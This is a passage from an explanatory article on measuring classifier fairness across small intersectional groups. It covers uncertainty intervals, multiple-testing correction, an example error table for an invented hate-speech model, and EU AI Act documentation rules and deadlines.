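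Groups get smaller with each attribute used to define them. Five racial groups and eight age groups produce 40 combinations, so 4,000 cases divided equally leave 100 in each. If the true error rate is 10% everywhere, chance alone would produce a gap of about 13 points between the best and worst combinations.

Researchers disagree about what to do with very small groups, as *(Un)certainty of (Un)fairness* (Duong and Conrad, 2024) describes. Kearns and colleagues proposed ignoring groups that make up a small fraction of the population, because otherwise critics could accuse any classifier of discriminating against some combination of attributes. Foulds and colleagues objected that small minorities are often the most vulnerable to discrimination. Evaluators can respect both concerns by publishing results for small groups with uncertainty intervals, but not treating a large gap as proof of bias.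 If an interval is too wide to be useful, they can collect more cases from that group.

Duong and Conrad instead combine a disparity and its uncertainty into one score. In their example, two companies each accept every applicant from one group and reject every applicant from another. Both have a disparity of 100%, but one has far fewer applicants, so its result could more easily be due to chance. They prefer that company because its unfairness is less certain. This is reasonable when someone must choose between the two, but it could reward an organisation for keeping few records. Reporting the disparity and its interval separately avoids that incentive.

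Refusals can also leave too few cases to compare. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave six language models multiple-choice questions about people described by race and either gender or social class. When a question gave too little information, the models usually chose the correct answer, that the person could not be identified. This left few other answers, so the measures of disparity between groups were not very informative.

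Checking many groups also increases the number of false findings. If an evaluator runs 34 independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 83%. Morla and colleagues ran 34 tests and corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05/34. That result and all those before it count as significant. The aim is to keep false findings to no more than 5% of all findings on average.

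Four results were significant, but this number depended on which tests the researchers included and how they corrected for multiple tests. Their original plan would have given six, but they changed it because some of the tests used overlapping data and would have counted the same evidence twice. A stricter correction would have left three. They report all three numbers, which is good practice because it shows readers how much the conclusion depends on these choices.

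### What to report

Most of these problems become visible when an evaluator publishes the counts. The evaluator could report the errors of the invented Model 2, which had an F1 of 0.80, as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Group described in the text | Hateful texts missed | False negative rate | Harmless texts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 200 | 12.5% (8.6 to 17.8) | 25 of 600 | 4.2% (2.8 to 6.1) |
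| B | 25 of 50 | 50.0% (36.6 to 63.4) | 25 of 150 | 16.7% (11.6 to 23.4) |

The miss rate is 37.5 points higher for group B, with an interval from about 23 to 51 points. Even with only 50 hateful texts about group B, the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The counts also let a reader calculate F1, precision, base rates and any ratio or difference.

A full report should also give the model's confidence in its right and wrong answers for each group, and a calibration measure or the Brier score. It should state how many cases from each group the model refused or sent to human review, and whether the error rates include them. It should also say who labelled the texts, how much they disagreed and how the evaluator settled disagreements. If the evaluator compared many groups or models, the report should say how many, including those that showed no difference.

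The European Union's AI Act will require some of this for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the requirement won't cover most hate speech classifiers.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation for the authorities. Article 11, as amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026; official text copied by the Future of Life Institute), requires this documentation to contain at least the elements listed in Annex IV, though smaller companies can provide them in a simplified form. In the original 2024 text of Annex IV, these elements include the system's overall accuracy, its accuracy for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on, and how the provider measured possible discriminatory effects. But the annex doesn't prescribe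 a disparity measure or set a maximum gap, so a provider could give one accuracy figure per group without separating false positives from false negatives.

The duty does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The amendments postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems was ready, the one on quality management.

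Measuring accuracy by group often requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or religion, which EU law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends an existing exception so that more organisations can use such data to detect and correct bias. They can do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The regulation does not require the newly covered organisations to check for bias in this way.
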